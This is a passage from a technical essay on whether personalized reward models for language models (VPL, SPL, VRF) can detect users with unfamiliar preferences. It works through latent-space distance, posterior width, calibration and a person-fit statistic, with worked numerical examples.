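These positions assume long histories and a model with no information about the missing feature. Encoders are less predictable, because the language model's vectors probably contain some information about citations, and a reference set in which the chosen answer always has citations may differ from anything the encoder received in training. Its output could then land almost anywhere, including far from the training users. But training did not reward the encoder for placing such a user far away, so a developer can't count on it.

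### Priors and weight limits keep users close

Some of the features that help these models predict from a few choices also make unusual users look ordinary. VPL's KL term, for example, adds a penalty of βR²/2 when a user's mean is a distance R from the centre. Suppose the model predicts a user's eight comparisons at chance when the mean is at the centre. Predicting all eight perfectly would raise the sum of log-probabilities by 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5. With β = 1, the penalty exceeds this gain when R is above about 3.3, so a mean farther out than that scores worse than one at the centre, however unusual the user's tastes are.

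The language experiments use much smaller KL weights. At Kim and Kim's default of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,900, so the prior barely constrains users' embeddings. In VPL's original runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities, the weight was zero, so there was no limit. A zero weight also means that nothing keeps the training users' embeddings close to the prior, so a user's density under the prior doesn't show whether that user is typical. To find out, a developer would have to fit a new distribution to the training users' embeddings, which had 512 or 1,024 dimensions in Poddar and colleagues' work.

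VRF's prior has a peak at each basis. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the KL term keeps users within the learned preference space, so that people who have made few choices benefit from patterns shared across the population. This is sensible for prediction, but it also gives a person with a new taste a position that suits someone else's taste.

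Requiring weights to be positive and add up to 1 sets a stricter limit on distance. No two such weight vectors can be more than √2 (about 1.4) apart, so even VRF's far-off user at (10, 10) gets ordinary-looking weights. The newcomer at the centre is equally far from all four bases and gets 25% on each, as does anyone with no strong preferences.

A prior centred on zero also gives users with opposite preferences nearly the same score. Kim and Kim found that when VPL's embedding carries information, swapping all of a user's choices roughly flips the sign of the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. A Gaussian centred on zero has the same density at z and −z, so if the training data contained only people who like short answers, the first person to prefer long ones would score as equally familiar. Kim and Kim's own model, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains its encoder to produce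 this mirror image, so its initial Gaussian has the same problem by design.

### Unfamiliar topics

An encoder's input is text that depends on both the user's preferences and the topics they ask about. Someone who prefers short answers might supply comparisons about orchids, while the training users mostly asked about cooking and tax. If that person lands far from the training users, the cause may be the topic rather than the preference for short answers.

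The problem is easy to see in VRF, because its encoder receives the average of the two response vectors as well as their difference, and the average reflects the topic. Training should teach the network to ignore content that doesn't help predict choices, but it can do this only for content in the training data.

In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to remove the topic from the encoder's input. The encoder receives only the difference between the two responses' last-token vectors, and no vector from the prompt. This probably helps, but it can't separate taste from topic completely. The language model processes each response after the prompt, so the response vectors can still carry information about the question. Two answers about orchids can also differ in ways that two answers about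 tax do not.

Poddar and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing every reference set from a fixed pool of comparisons, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. All users answered questions from the same list, so topic is unlikely to explain the separate clusters for helpfulness and honesty users in their plot of GPT-2 embeddings. They list the fixed pool as a limitation because they would like VPL to learn from choices people make naturally during a conversation, but that change would also remove the control for topic.

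Work on ordinary reward models has the same ambiguity. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) adapted an energy-based detection score from image classification to reward models and used it to detect unfamiliar prompts and responses. Their reward model did not model individual users, so their results don't show whether such a score can detect an unfamiliar user.

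A developer can check whether the text of a new user's comparisons explains the distance by simulating how each known type of user would have chosen on the same comparisons, then encoding the simulated reference sets. If the simulated users land as far from the training users as the real one does, the text accounts for the distance, but if only the real user lands that far away, the choices must have contributed.

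### When the embedding carries nothing

Distance can reveal an unusual user only if a user's position in the latent space depends on their choices. After posterior collapse it doesn't, so distances between users carry no information about taste. Mahalanobis distance can even be misleading, because dividing by a variance close to zero turns numerical noise into large scores.

Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units. A dimension of the embedding is active if its posterior mean varies enough across the reference sets in the evaluation data:

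$$\mathrm{AU} = \big|\{u : \mathrm{Var}(\mu_u) > 0.005\}\big|.$$

A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1 for the prior, so a dimension needs to vary only slightly to count as active. The experiments covered VPL and SPL with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, trained on two versions of UltraFeedback, one with two user types (helpfulness and honesty) and one with four (adding instruction-following and truthfulness). They used three KL weights and two sizes of Llama 3 model, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average percentage of active dimensions.

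| Model size | KL weight | VPL, two types | SPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 73 | 0 | 77 |
| 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88 | 93 | 0 | 82 |
| 3B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 | 70 | 0 | 77 |
| 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 92 | 0 | 94 |
| 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 91 | 97 | 0 | 96 |
| 8B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 | 90 | 0 | 86 |

With four types, VPL had no active dimensions in any setting. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a single shared reward, while SPL reached about 62%. With two types, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest KL weight but stayed active at the middle one. This is surprising because the KL term pulls users towards the prior, so the smallest weight should cause the least collapse.

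Kim and Kim's explanation involves more than the KL term. They suggest that choices about complex text are noisy and hard to compress, so the embedding is unreliable early in training, and that the reward network can do fairly well from the prompt and response alone. Once the network stops using the embedding, even a tiny KL penalty is enough to pull the curve back to the prior. They saw this happen in VPL, where the means and log-variances carried some signal at first and then drifted towards zero.

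SPL counters this by encoding every reference set twice, once as given and once with all the choices swapped. An extra loss pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the two variances equal. The model then passes its Gaussian through a normalizing flow, a series of invertible transformations that can give it a more complicated shape. The two parts depend on each other. On the four-type data with the 8B model, the flow alone gave 11% active units, and adding the swap loss raised this to 94%.

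A high count of active units doesn't prove that the embedding captures users' preferences. On the two-type data at the middle KL weight, about 90% of VPL's units were active, but it predicted choices no better than a shared reward (62.4% against 62.3% for the 3B model, and 62.7% against 62.6% for the 8B). The means varied from one reference set to another because of something that didn't help to predict choices. The topics of the comparisons are a likely cause, though Kim and Kim didn't test this. In such an embedding, users could be far apart without the distance score measuring any difference in what they like.

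VPL does not always collapse. Poddar and colleagues reported 61.5% accuracy for VPL on their four-type data, compared with 53.5% for a shared reward. They had removed the pairs on which all types agreed, leaving about 7,500 per user, and set the KL weight to zero. In Kim and Kim's two-type data, a shared reward gets 62%, which is higher than it could get if two equally common types disagreed on every pair. When types agree more often, the embedding adds less information, which may be why the reward network learns not to use it.

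Koo and colleagues report collapse in a federated version of VPL, in which training data stays on each user's device and only model updates and summary statistics go to a central server. Half of the clients had only helpfulness comparisons and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. With a standard Gaussian prior, the embeddings of the two groups stayed mixed throughout training. The groups separated clearly when the researchers replaced the prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions and added a loss that pulls each client towards one of two prototype points.

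Their evidence for collapse is weaker than Kim and Kim's. It consists of two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together but not to preserve distances. The supposedly collapsed model also did much better than a comparable one without user embeddings. With ten clients and the smaller language model, judges preferred its answers to a fixed baseline's 62% of the time on helpfulness, against 49% for the model without embeddings. A latent that carried no information would not obviously produce such a gain, so "poorly separated" may describe it better than "collapsed". The separation in the improved model is also hard to interpret. The two groups held different comparisons as well as different preferences, so some of the distance between them may come from the text.

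The prototypes may also make novelty detection harder, because an encoder that learns to place every client near one of two points may place a third kind of client there too. If the third kind lands elsewhere, the tight clusters make it easy to spot. Koo and colleagues didn't include a third kind of client, so we can't tell from their results which would happen.

### What image models suggest

VPL is based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a distribution over a latent space and reconstructs the input from it. Researchers have long tried to use such models to detect unfamiliar images, with mixed results. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher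 likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

Part of their explanation is geometric. The house-number images have a similar average to the photographs but vary less, so they sit inside the training distribution. The citation-lover, at (0, 0), is in much the same situation. The comparison is imperfect because the image study's score is the likelihood of a whole image, not a position in latent space.

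A detector could also flag users who are too close to the centre, but the result depends on whether it uses each user's mean or a random draw from each user's distribution. In a 1,024-dimensional standard Gaussian, a random draw lies about 32 from the centre, and almost every draw falls between 30 and 34. Practically none fall near the centre, even though the density is highest there. In a collapsed model, every user's mean is near zero, so all users look too central if the detector uses means, but they all look typical if it uses random draws, which lie about 32 out. Even in a model that works well, the users near the centre include moderates and people who have answered few questions.

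In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of distance scores on image classifiers, arguing that distance in a classifier's feature space is not the same as novelty. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them, and an aeroplane can share enough of those features to land among the cats or the dogs. A reward model likewise learns the features that separate its training users, so an unusual user may land among those users.

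Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that Mahalanobis distance works much better on some image models than on others, and they trace this to large variations in the length of the feature vectors. Rescaling every vector to the same length helped. In a preference model, however, the length of a user's weight vector reflects how strongly they feel. Rescaling would remove that information, so a user at (4, 0) would be indistinguishable from one at (2, 0).

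### Where distance does work

Distance from the training users is a reasonable novelty score when the model already has the features that matter to the new user and no training users are in the same part of the space.

D² can flag a user whose preferences are the opposite of a training type's, provided it uses the training users' actual mean instead of a prior centred on zero. If the long-answer type is removed from the example, the mean of the remaining three types moves to (0.67, 0), and each of the three still has a D² of 2. A new user at (−2, 0) has a D² of 8 and is 2.8 from the nearest training user, so both D² and the distance to the nearest training user flag them.

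New combinations of known tastes are detectable when they break a pattern, and these are the cases Mahalanobis distance detects best. Suppose people who like short answers nearly always like a cool tone, so the brevity and warmth weights have a correlation of −0.9, and each has a variance of 2. Someone at (1.4, −1.4), who likes brief and cool answers, has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 1.0. Someone at (1.4, 1.4), who likes brief and warm answers, has a D² of 19.6, although neither weight is unusual by itself.

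Without such a pattern, a new combination can go undetected. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, simulated users either like or dislike each of 13 features. If likes count as 1, dislikes count as −1, and the training raters cover the combinations evenly, then every possible user has a D² of 13, including the ones held out. The nearest-neighbour score is also unreliable here, because a held-out user and a training rater with a unique combination are both 2 away from anyone who differs from them on a single feature.

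Extreme tastes also produce large distances, as the user at (4, 0) shows, but an ordinary person who chooses consistently can land far away too, because their estimated weights can grow too large. Before treating a distant user as new, a developer would want to know how precisely the model has estimated their position.

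## Is the model less certain about an unusual user?

The model is usually no less certain about an unusual user. A user whose taste the model has no feature for tends to get a narrower posterior than an ordinary user who answered the same questions. Posterior spread mostly depends on how many questions the user has answered and how informative those questions were. When the answers themselves affect the spread, they often make it narrower for an unusual user, which is the opposite of what would help detect novelty.

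A model could be uncertain about a user for four reasons. The user may have answered too few questions. The questions may reveal little because nearly everyone answers them the same way. The user's answers may be inconsistent. Or the model may lack a feature that matters to the user, which is the case a novelty detector needs to find.

### How the answers affect the variance

The simplest case is a model in which users give a number for how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose each rating is wᵀxᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance s², where w is the user's weights and xᵢ the difference between the two answers' features. If the prior on w is a Gaussian with variance τ² in every dimension, the posterior covariance is

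$$\Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The ratings do not appear in this formula, so they don't affect how certain the model is. With both variances equal to 1, a user who rates 20 pairs that differ by one unit of brevity gets a variance of 1/21, or 0.048, whether they rate the shorter answer 2 points better every time or alternate between +2 and −2. Their estimated weight is 1.9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

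Personalized reward models learn from choices, so the Bradley-Terry version matters more. Its posterior has no simple formula, but the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The precision matrix of that Gaussian, the inverse of its covariance, is

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the fitted weights give to one of the answers in pair i. This is the curvature matrix that Shenfeld and colleagues use in PReF, with 1/τ² in place of their penalty β.

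The answers now affect the precision through pᵢ. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred. For a pair that differs by one unit of brevity, the factor is 0.25 for a user with a brevity weight of 0 and 0.105 for a user with a weight of 2, so the question adds more than twice as much precision for the first user.

The table applies the formula to a single brevity weight with a prior variance of 1.

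| What the user did | Fitted weight | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the shorter answer in all 3 pairs, one unit apart | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Compared 20 pairs of equal length | 0 | 1.00 |
| Picked the shorter answer in all 20 pairs, 0.1 units apart | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Picked the shorter answer in all 20 pairs, one unit apart | 2.13 | 0.34 |
| Picked it in 18 of 20 | 1.54 | 0.26 |
| Picked it in 15 of 20 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
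| Picked it in 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.17 |

The variance stays high when a user has given too few answers or the questions were uninformative, but inconsistent answers lower it. The model is about twice as certain about the user who split 10 to 10 as about the user who always chose the same way, whether the first is clicking at random or is the newcomer who cares only about citations. The approximation does not cause this difference, since numerically integrating the exact posteriors gives variances of 0.17 for the split user and 0.36 for the consistent one.

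The narrow posterior is correct that the newcomer doesn't care about brevity. A user who always picks the shorter answer might have a weight of 2, 3 or more, and 20 identical picks aren't enough to tell which, while a user who splits evenly almost certainly has a weight near 0. But a posterior only compares weights within the model, on the assumption that some setting of them describes the user.

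This spread can do worse than chance as a novelty score. If newcomers and users of the short-answer type all answer the 20 questions above, a detector that flags wide posteriors has an AUROC of about 0.006. Flagging narrow posteriors instead raises the AUROC to 0.994, but it doesn't separate newcomers from people who like warm answers. Both groups' answers to these questions split the same way, so the AUROC between them is 0.5.

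The reversed detector fails because users' answers affect the variance only through the fitted weights. If two users answer the same questions and get the same fitted weights, they have the same variance, so the detector can't distinguish them even if they got those weights for different reasons.

### Could the model notice inconsistency?

The rating model could be less certain about an unusual user if it estimated each user's noise instead of assuming a value. The ratings of the user who alternates between +2 and −2 have a variance of about 4. Using this instead of s² = 1 raises that user's posterior variance from 0.048 to 0.17, while the consistent user's would fall towards zero.

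The same fix doesn't work for choices. Suppose each user has a temperature T, so that the probability of a pick is σ(wᵀx/T). Doubling both w and T leaves this probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices whether a person is noisy with strong tastes or careful with weak ones. Ratings would help if the developer kept them. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and language models, includes scores for several responses to each prompt, but *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* pairs only the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each interaction and discards how far apart the scores were.

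Two experiments with inconsistent answers could have tested whether a trained encoder does any better, but neither reported the width of the posterior. Poddar and colleagues flipped labels in their users' reference sets and reported reward accuracy. Kim and Kim trained SPL on four-type data with a quarter of the preferences flipped, and its accuracy hardly changed (61.4%, against 61.6% without the noise). They also reported active units, but these depend only on the posterior means.

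There is more evidence about uninformative questions. In one of Poddar and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot tidies a kitchen for users who sort objects either by material or by function. The robot asks where some of the objects belong to learn how a user sorts, and it identified users more accurately when it asked more questions. Poddar and colleagues explain that questions both kinds of user answer the same way produce a high-variance posterior. The formula predicts this, though they plotted accuracy rather than variance. When they selected the questions expected to reveal the most about the embedding, about two did as well as roughly eight random ones.

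The paper's conclusion also suggests that a model could stop or refuse to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about a user. In the Bradley-Terry model above, informative questions always reduce the uncertainty, and they reduce it fastest for users near the centre, so the newcomer would pass this check sooner than most people.

### Users with opposite tastes

Reversing all of a user's answers changes pᵢ to 1 − pᵢ, which leaves pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) unchanged. With a prior centred on zero, a user who picks the longer answer 20 times out of 20 gets a weight of −2.13 and a variance of 0.34, the same variance as a user who always picks the shorter answer.

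Kim and Kim found the same pattern in a trained VPL encoder. They used Pets, a small dataset whose only prompt asks for a description of a pet. Its two types of user agree that birds are best and rabbits worst but disagree about dogs and cats. Throughout training, they tracked how far the posterior mean and the log-variance each moved when they swapped all of a user's choices.

The test used two language models. With the 3B Llama model, the original and swapped means were similar at first, then moved apart until each was roughly the negative of the other. The log-variances stayed nearly equal, so the reversal changed the encoder's mean but hardly its uncertainty. With the 8B model, VPL suffered posterior collapse, and swapping eventually changed neither the mean nor the variance.

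Whether this counts as missing a new kind of user depends on which comparisons the reference sets contain. In Poddar and colleagues' original version of Pets, they contain only dog-against-cat pairs. If Kim and Kim built theirs the same way, the swap turns a dog person into a cat person, a kind of user already in the training data, who should get an ordinary variance. A swapped set in which the user prefers rabbits to birds would be a better test, because no training user has that taste.

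SPL makes the pattern part of its training, through the extra loss that pushes the two means in opposite directions and keeps the variances alike. If μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for a user, and the subscript marks the swapped version, that loss is the average over users of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

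where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and η sets the importance of the second term. In the normalizing flow that follows, the network that rescales the Gaussian receives only the part of the encoder's context that stays the same under a swap.

This is a sensible way to keep the embedding informative, but it removes a possible sign that a user is unusual. On the four-type UltraFeedback data, a swapped user prefers the response that scores lower on helpfulness, honesty or another quality. No training user does that, yet SPL trains its encoder to give such a user much the same variance as a normal one. The variances can still differ, because the cosine does not depend on the length of the log-variance vector. If every log-variance went from −1 to −0.5 after a swap, the curve would be wider in every dimension and the second term would still be zero, but nothing in the loss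 encourages that widening.

Even with a prior fitted to the actual training users, the model can be more certain about an unusual user than a typical one. Suppose the training users all like short answers, with weights that average 2 and have a variance of 0.25. Someone who picks the shorter answer in all 20 pairs then gets a posterior variance of 0.18, while the first person to pick the longer answer in all 20 gets 0.11. The second person's variance is lower because their choices conflict with the prior, which puts the estimate at −0.22, close to the point where each choice adds the most precision.

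### Conflicting choices in VRF

The VRF paper opens with the idea that a user whose choices spread across several styles should have a more uncertain estimate than one who sticks to one style. Its formula for combining comparisons doesn't have this effect, because the user's precision is the sum of the comparisons' precisions.

Suppose four comparisons each have a variance of 1 on the brevity dimension. If their means are all 2, the user's curve has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. If their means are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the curve has a mean of 0, but its variance is still 0.25.

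A developer could recover the missing information from numbers that VRF already computes. On each dimension, the quantity

$$\sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_u)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

measures how much the comparisons disagree. It is 0 for the first user and 16 for the second. If the four comparisons were independent noisy readings of one fixed taste, it would average 3. The encoder learned its variances in order to predict choices, so they may not describe this kind of scatter accurately, and a developer would have to find the normal range from known users.

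The paper's case study of four PRISM users seems to contradict the formula. User A has 19 comparisons and a tight curve, and User B has 3 and a spread of 0.75, as one would expect from the numbers of comparisons alone. But Users C and D have 10 comparisons each, and C's spread of 0.56 is higher than D's. The paper attributes this to C's more varied preferences, which cover five bases while D's cover two.

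The difference can only come from the variances of the individual comparisons. If all of a user's comparisons had the same standard deviation, it would be about 1.8 for C and 1.3 for B. With comparisons as precise as B's, C would have had a spread of 0.41. VRF's network processes each comparison separately, so it can't widen a curve because one choice conflicts with another. C may have made more choices that reveal little, perhaps because some styles are harder to read from a single pair. The coverage of the bases comes from a separate step, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned each choice to one of the learned styles. We can't tell from four hand-picked users whether spread and variety are correlated in general.

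VRF's second variance measures how much the bases' predictions differ for a particular pair. In the running example, the newcomer at (0, 0) has 25% of her weight on each of the four bases. For two equally warm answers a unit apart in brevity, the bases predict reward differences of 2, −2, 0 and 0, so their variance is 2. For a typical user at (2, 0), who has 96% of the weight on one basis, it is 0.14. This score does rank the newcomer above the known types, but it ranks everyone else near the centre just as high, including people with weak preferences. If answers with citations are usually longer and the newcomer lands at (−1.4, 0) as a result, her score falls to 0.43, below the 1.07 of the harmless user who likes both brief and warm answers.

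### Does a wide posterior predict errors?

A score can fail to detect novelty and still tell a developer whose predictions to distrust. The VRF paper offers two results on this. The first sorts unseen users into three groups by their spread, averaged over the 64 dimensions, and compares the accuracy of the different methods within each group. VRF did best in all three, on PRISM and on two other datasets. (The PRISM comparison leaves out PReF because its performance was unstable.)

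This shows that VRF's advantage doesn't depend on low uncertainty about the user. It is weak evidence about what the spread measures, especially on PRISM, where reference sets vary in size and the high-uncertainty group probably contains many users with few comparisons. PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, gives a cleaner test because each unseen user has about nine comparisons, so differences in spread should come mostly from the content of the comparisons. But the seen and unseen users have tastes drawn from the same distribution, so a wide posterior in this experiment can't be a response to a new type of user.

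The second result concerns calibration, meaning whether choices the model predicts with 80% probability happen 80% of the time. The paper compares VRF with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model (BT) that ignores differences between users. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. Log loss and the Brier score also reflect accuracy. Always predicting 50% would give a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better for all three. TL;DR is a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and n is the number of training comparisons per seen user.

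| Dataset | Log loss, BT → VRF | Brier score, BT → VRF | ECE, BT → VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 0.258 → 0.175 | 0.073 → 0.046 | 0.016 → 0.010 |
| PRISM | 0.686 → 0.635 | 0.240 → 0.224 | 0.084 → 0.027 |
| TL;DR, n = 100 | 0.757 → 0.686 | 0.260 → 0.239 | 0.135 → 0.076 |
| TL;DR, n = 150 | 0.728 → 0.720 | 0.250 → 0.245 | 0.116 → 0.122 |

The improvement on PRISM is clear. On PersonalLLM, VRF's ECE varies between runs by almost as much as its average value, so the gain on that measure could be chance. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons, the log loss is still worse than that of a model that always predicts 50%, so some confident predictions were badly wrong even for ordinary annotators.

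The paper credits the gains to the formula that moves predictions towards 50% when the bases disagree. But VRF is also personalized, unlike BT, and the table can't separate the two effects. The variance in the formula is the disagreement between bases, not the spread of the user's posterior.

Average calibration can also hide a model's failure on a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users have new tastes, and the model predicts their choices with 90% confidence but is right only half the time. This adds at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 to the ECE. A model could therefore have a lower ECE than VRF's 0.027 on PRISM and still do no better than chance for these users.

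### Posteriors that can widen

The newcomer's narrow posterior comes from a single bell-shaped prior that allows any weight, including zero. A model that recognizes only a few distinct types behaves differently, so none of this proves that spread must fail in every model.

The four types from the start each begin with a probability of 25%. The newcomer compares 20 pairs that differ in brevity and 20 that differ in warmth, by one unit each. If she splits both sets 10 to 10, her choices are equally likely under all four types, so the posterior stays at 25% for each. An ordinary user's posterior has nearly always settled on one type after 40 comparisons. A detector that flags everyone for whom no type has reached 95% catches about 58% of newcomers and wrongly flags about 2% of known users.

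The signal weakens as the newcomer answers more questions. If she picks the shorter answer 12 times instead of 10, the probability of the short-answer type rises to 96%. Small imbalances like this are normal for someone choosing at random, and their absolute size grows with the number of questions. After 100 pairs of each kind, the detector catches only about 30% of newcomers. The other 70% look like confirmed members of a known type, and which type is a matter of chance. The detector also flags random clickers at exactly the same rate as newcomers, and would often flag the user who likes both brief and warm answers.

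VPL's encoder is more flexible. Its attention layer combines all of a user's comparisons, so unlike VRF's network it could learn to produce a wide curve whenever choices conflict, but training does little to encourage this. When a training user's choices are hard to predict, the objective favours predictions near 50%. The encoder can produce these by widening the curve, or equally well by keeping it narrow and moving the mean to a point that represents indifference. In VPL's larger language experiments the KL weight was zero, so no term in the objective favoured a wider curve.

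A developer could train the encoder to be less certain about unusual users by simulating some and adding a loss that rewards a wide posterior for them. Their reference sets might mix the choices of two real people, reverse some of one person's choices, or follow an invented rule such as always preferring the answer with more sources. SPL already builds one artificial user of this kind for every real one, so only its loss would need to change. I expect the trained encoder would widen its posterior for the kinds of oddity it saw in training. Whether it would also do so for a taste that nobody thought to simulate is an open question, and it matters more than performance on the simulated cases.

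Another option is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the model with different random starting points. Uncertainty about a user could then be measured by how much the copies' predictions differ, rather than by the spread of a single posterior. In theory, this could help because the training data don't determine how a model represents citations, so different copies may retain different traces of that feature. Their predictions would then differ for the newcomer but not for other users. If every copy discards the feature, their predictions will match, because they will all place her at the centre and give each option a 50% chance of being chosen.

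Any comparison of the copies would have to use their predictions, because the axes of the latent space differ between training runs. VRF's results average five runs and SPL's main results average three, so small ensembles of both already exist. Both papers report how much accuracy varies across these runs, but not how much the runs disagree about individual users.

### Encoders outside their training data

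The derivations so far describe a correct posterior. An encoder only approximates it, and the approximation may fail for an unusual user. Statisticians have studied this problem in amortized Bayesian inference, where a network learns from simulated datasets to output posteriors in a single pass. The simulated datasets correspond to VPL's training users.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of inference, contrasts such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that computes the posterior afresh for each dataset. When real data have structure that the simulations lacked, the network's output can differ from the model's true posterior and depend instead on the network's training distribution and architecture. The reported uncertainty may then not correspond to any coherent application of Bayes' rule. For a novel user, the encoder's spread could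 therefore be too wide or too narrow. Even a wide spread could be an accident of training that a second run might not repeat.

The library's developers also discuss training on simulations that include outliers, a remedy much like the simulated odd users. This reduces accuracy somewhat but makes the estimates robust to far more contaminated data. That robustness can make unusual users harder to detect, because an encoder that has learned to disregard strange comparisons may give a strange user an ordinary posterior.

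*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) uses the summary network's output for detection, not the posterior's width. The summary network compresses each dataset into a few numbers before the posterior is computed, and the method measures how far the summaries of new data lie from those of the simulated data. In one experiment, where the task was to recover two means, the researchers altered the prior, the noise and the simulator by increasing amounts and tracked both this distance and the error in the posterior. Both were low when the model was correct.

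The result depended heavily on the size of the summary. Two numbers are enough to recover two means, but a network that produced only two could not detect that the noise had changed. A network with more outputs than the task required gave very different results on the same data. An embedding that holds only brevity and warmth has the same limitation as the two-number summary. It keeps everything the model needs for its usual predictions but loses the evidence that a user differs in some other way. A larger embedding has room for that evidence, but training a reward model only to predict its existing users' choices does not specifically reward keeping it.

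## Do poor predictions of a user's choices reveal more?

The four-type model can misclassify the newcomer who cares only about citations as someone who likes short answers if, by chance, she picks the shorter answer 12 times and the longer one 8 times. The model then places her at a known type's position with almost no posterior spread, so neither score flags her. But it also predicts that she will pick the shorter answer in 87% of new pairs, and she will do so in only about half. A dozen more choices will usually be enough to reveal the error.

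A user's held-out choices, meaning those outside the reference set, carry information that the embedding lacks. Position and spread depend only on the reference set, while a fit score compares the model's predictions with the held-out choices. If a user prefers answers with citations, that preference affects her choices, and therefore the model's errors, even when no direction in the latent space represents it.

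### A statistic from psychological testing

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests. They estimate a person's ability from right and wrong answers, then check whether the pattern of answers makes sense for someone of that ability. They call this check person-fit assessment. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) describes l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams published in 1985, as one of the most popular person-fit statistics.

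It carries over easily to choices between responses. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the first response in pair i, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the user picks that response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the user's choices is

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[X_i \ln p_i + (1 - X_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\big].$$

If the model's probabilities are right for this user, the mean and variance of ℓ are

$$E(\ell) = \sum_i \big[p_i \ln p_i + (1 - p_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\Big[\ln\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\Big]^2,$$

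and the statistic is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}} = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - p_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}.$$

A large negative value means that the user keeps making choices to which the model gave a low probability. Each error has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the predicted difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry model, so errors count for more when the model was more confident. The weight is 2.94 for a prediction of 95% and 0.41 for one of 60%.

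In another version of the newcomer example, the model has free weights and answers that cite sources are usually longer. The model gives her a brevity weight of −1.4, which predicts that she will pick the longer of two answers 80% of the time. A developer tests this on 12 new pairs in which the shorter answer cites sources as often as the longer one. She picks the longer answer in 6. Each choice of the longer answer adds ln 0.8 = −0.22 to ℓ, and each choice of the shorter one adds ln 0.2 = −1.61, for a total of −11.0. The expected total is −6.0 and the standard deviation is 1.92, so l_z = −5.0/1.92 = −2.6.

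With equal predictions, l_z only compares the actual number of hits with the expected number. Here the expected number is 9.6, with a standard deviation of 1.39, so the actual 6 is 2.6 standard deviations below it. A normal curve puts the chance of a result this low at 0.5%, but the exact binomial probability is 1.9%, so the normal curve is only a rough guide with a dozen choices.

The formulas also assume that the model fits ordinary users. Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The Use of the lz and lz\* Person-Fit Statistics*, argue that one should check the model's general fit before judging how well it fits any person. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% for choices that ordinary users make 70% of the time. After 50 choices, the average ordinary user would have an l_z of −1.8. A developer with an overconfident model should compare new users' scores with those of known users rather than with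 the normal curve.

### Reusing the reference set

Computing l_z on the same answers used to fit a user's embedding makes every user look more typical than they are, because the model has already adjusted the embedding to match those answers. Developers may be tempted to do this because users supply few choices.

Tom Snijders worked out a correction in 2001. For a model with one estimated trait per person, write gᵢ for the predicted log-odds ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) and p′ᵢ for how fast pᵢ changes with the trait. In the simpler form that Sinharay derives, the variance of the numerator of l_z becomes

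$$\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\,g_i^2 \;-\; \frac{\big(\sum_i p_i'\, g_i\big)^2}{I}, \qquad I = \sum_i \frac{(p_i')^2}{p_i(1 - p_i)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary variance. The second is the amount by which fitting reduces it. This amount can't be negative, so the correct variance is never larger than the one used in l_z.

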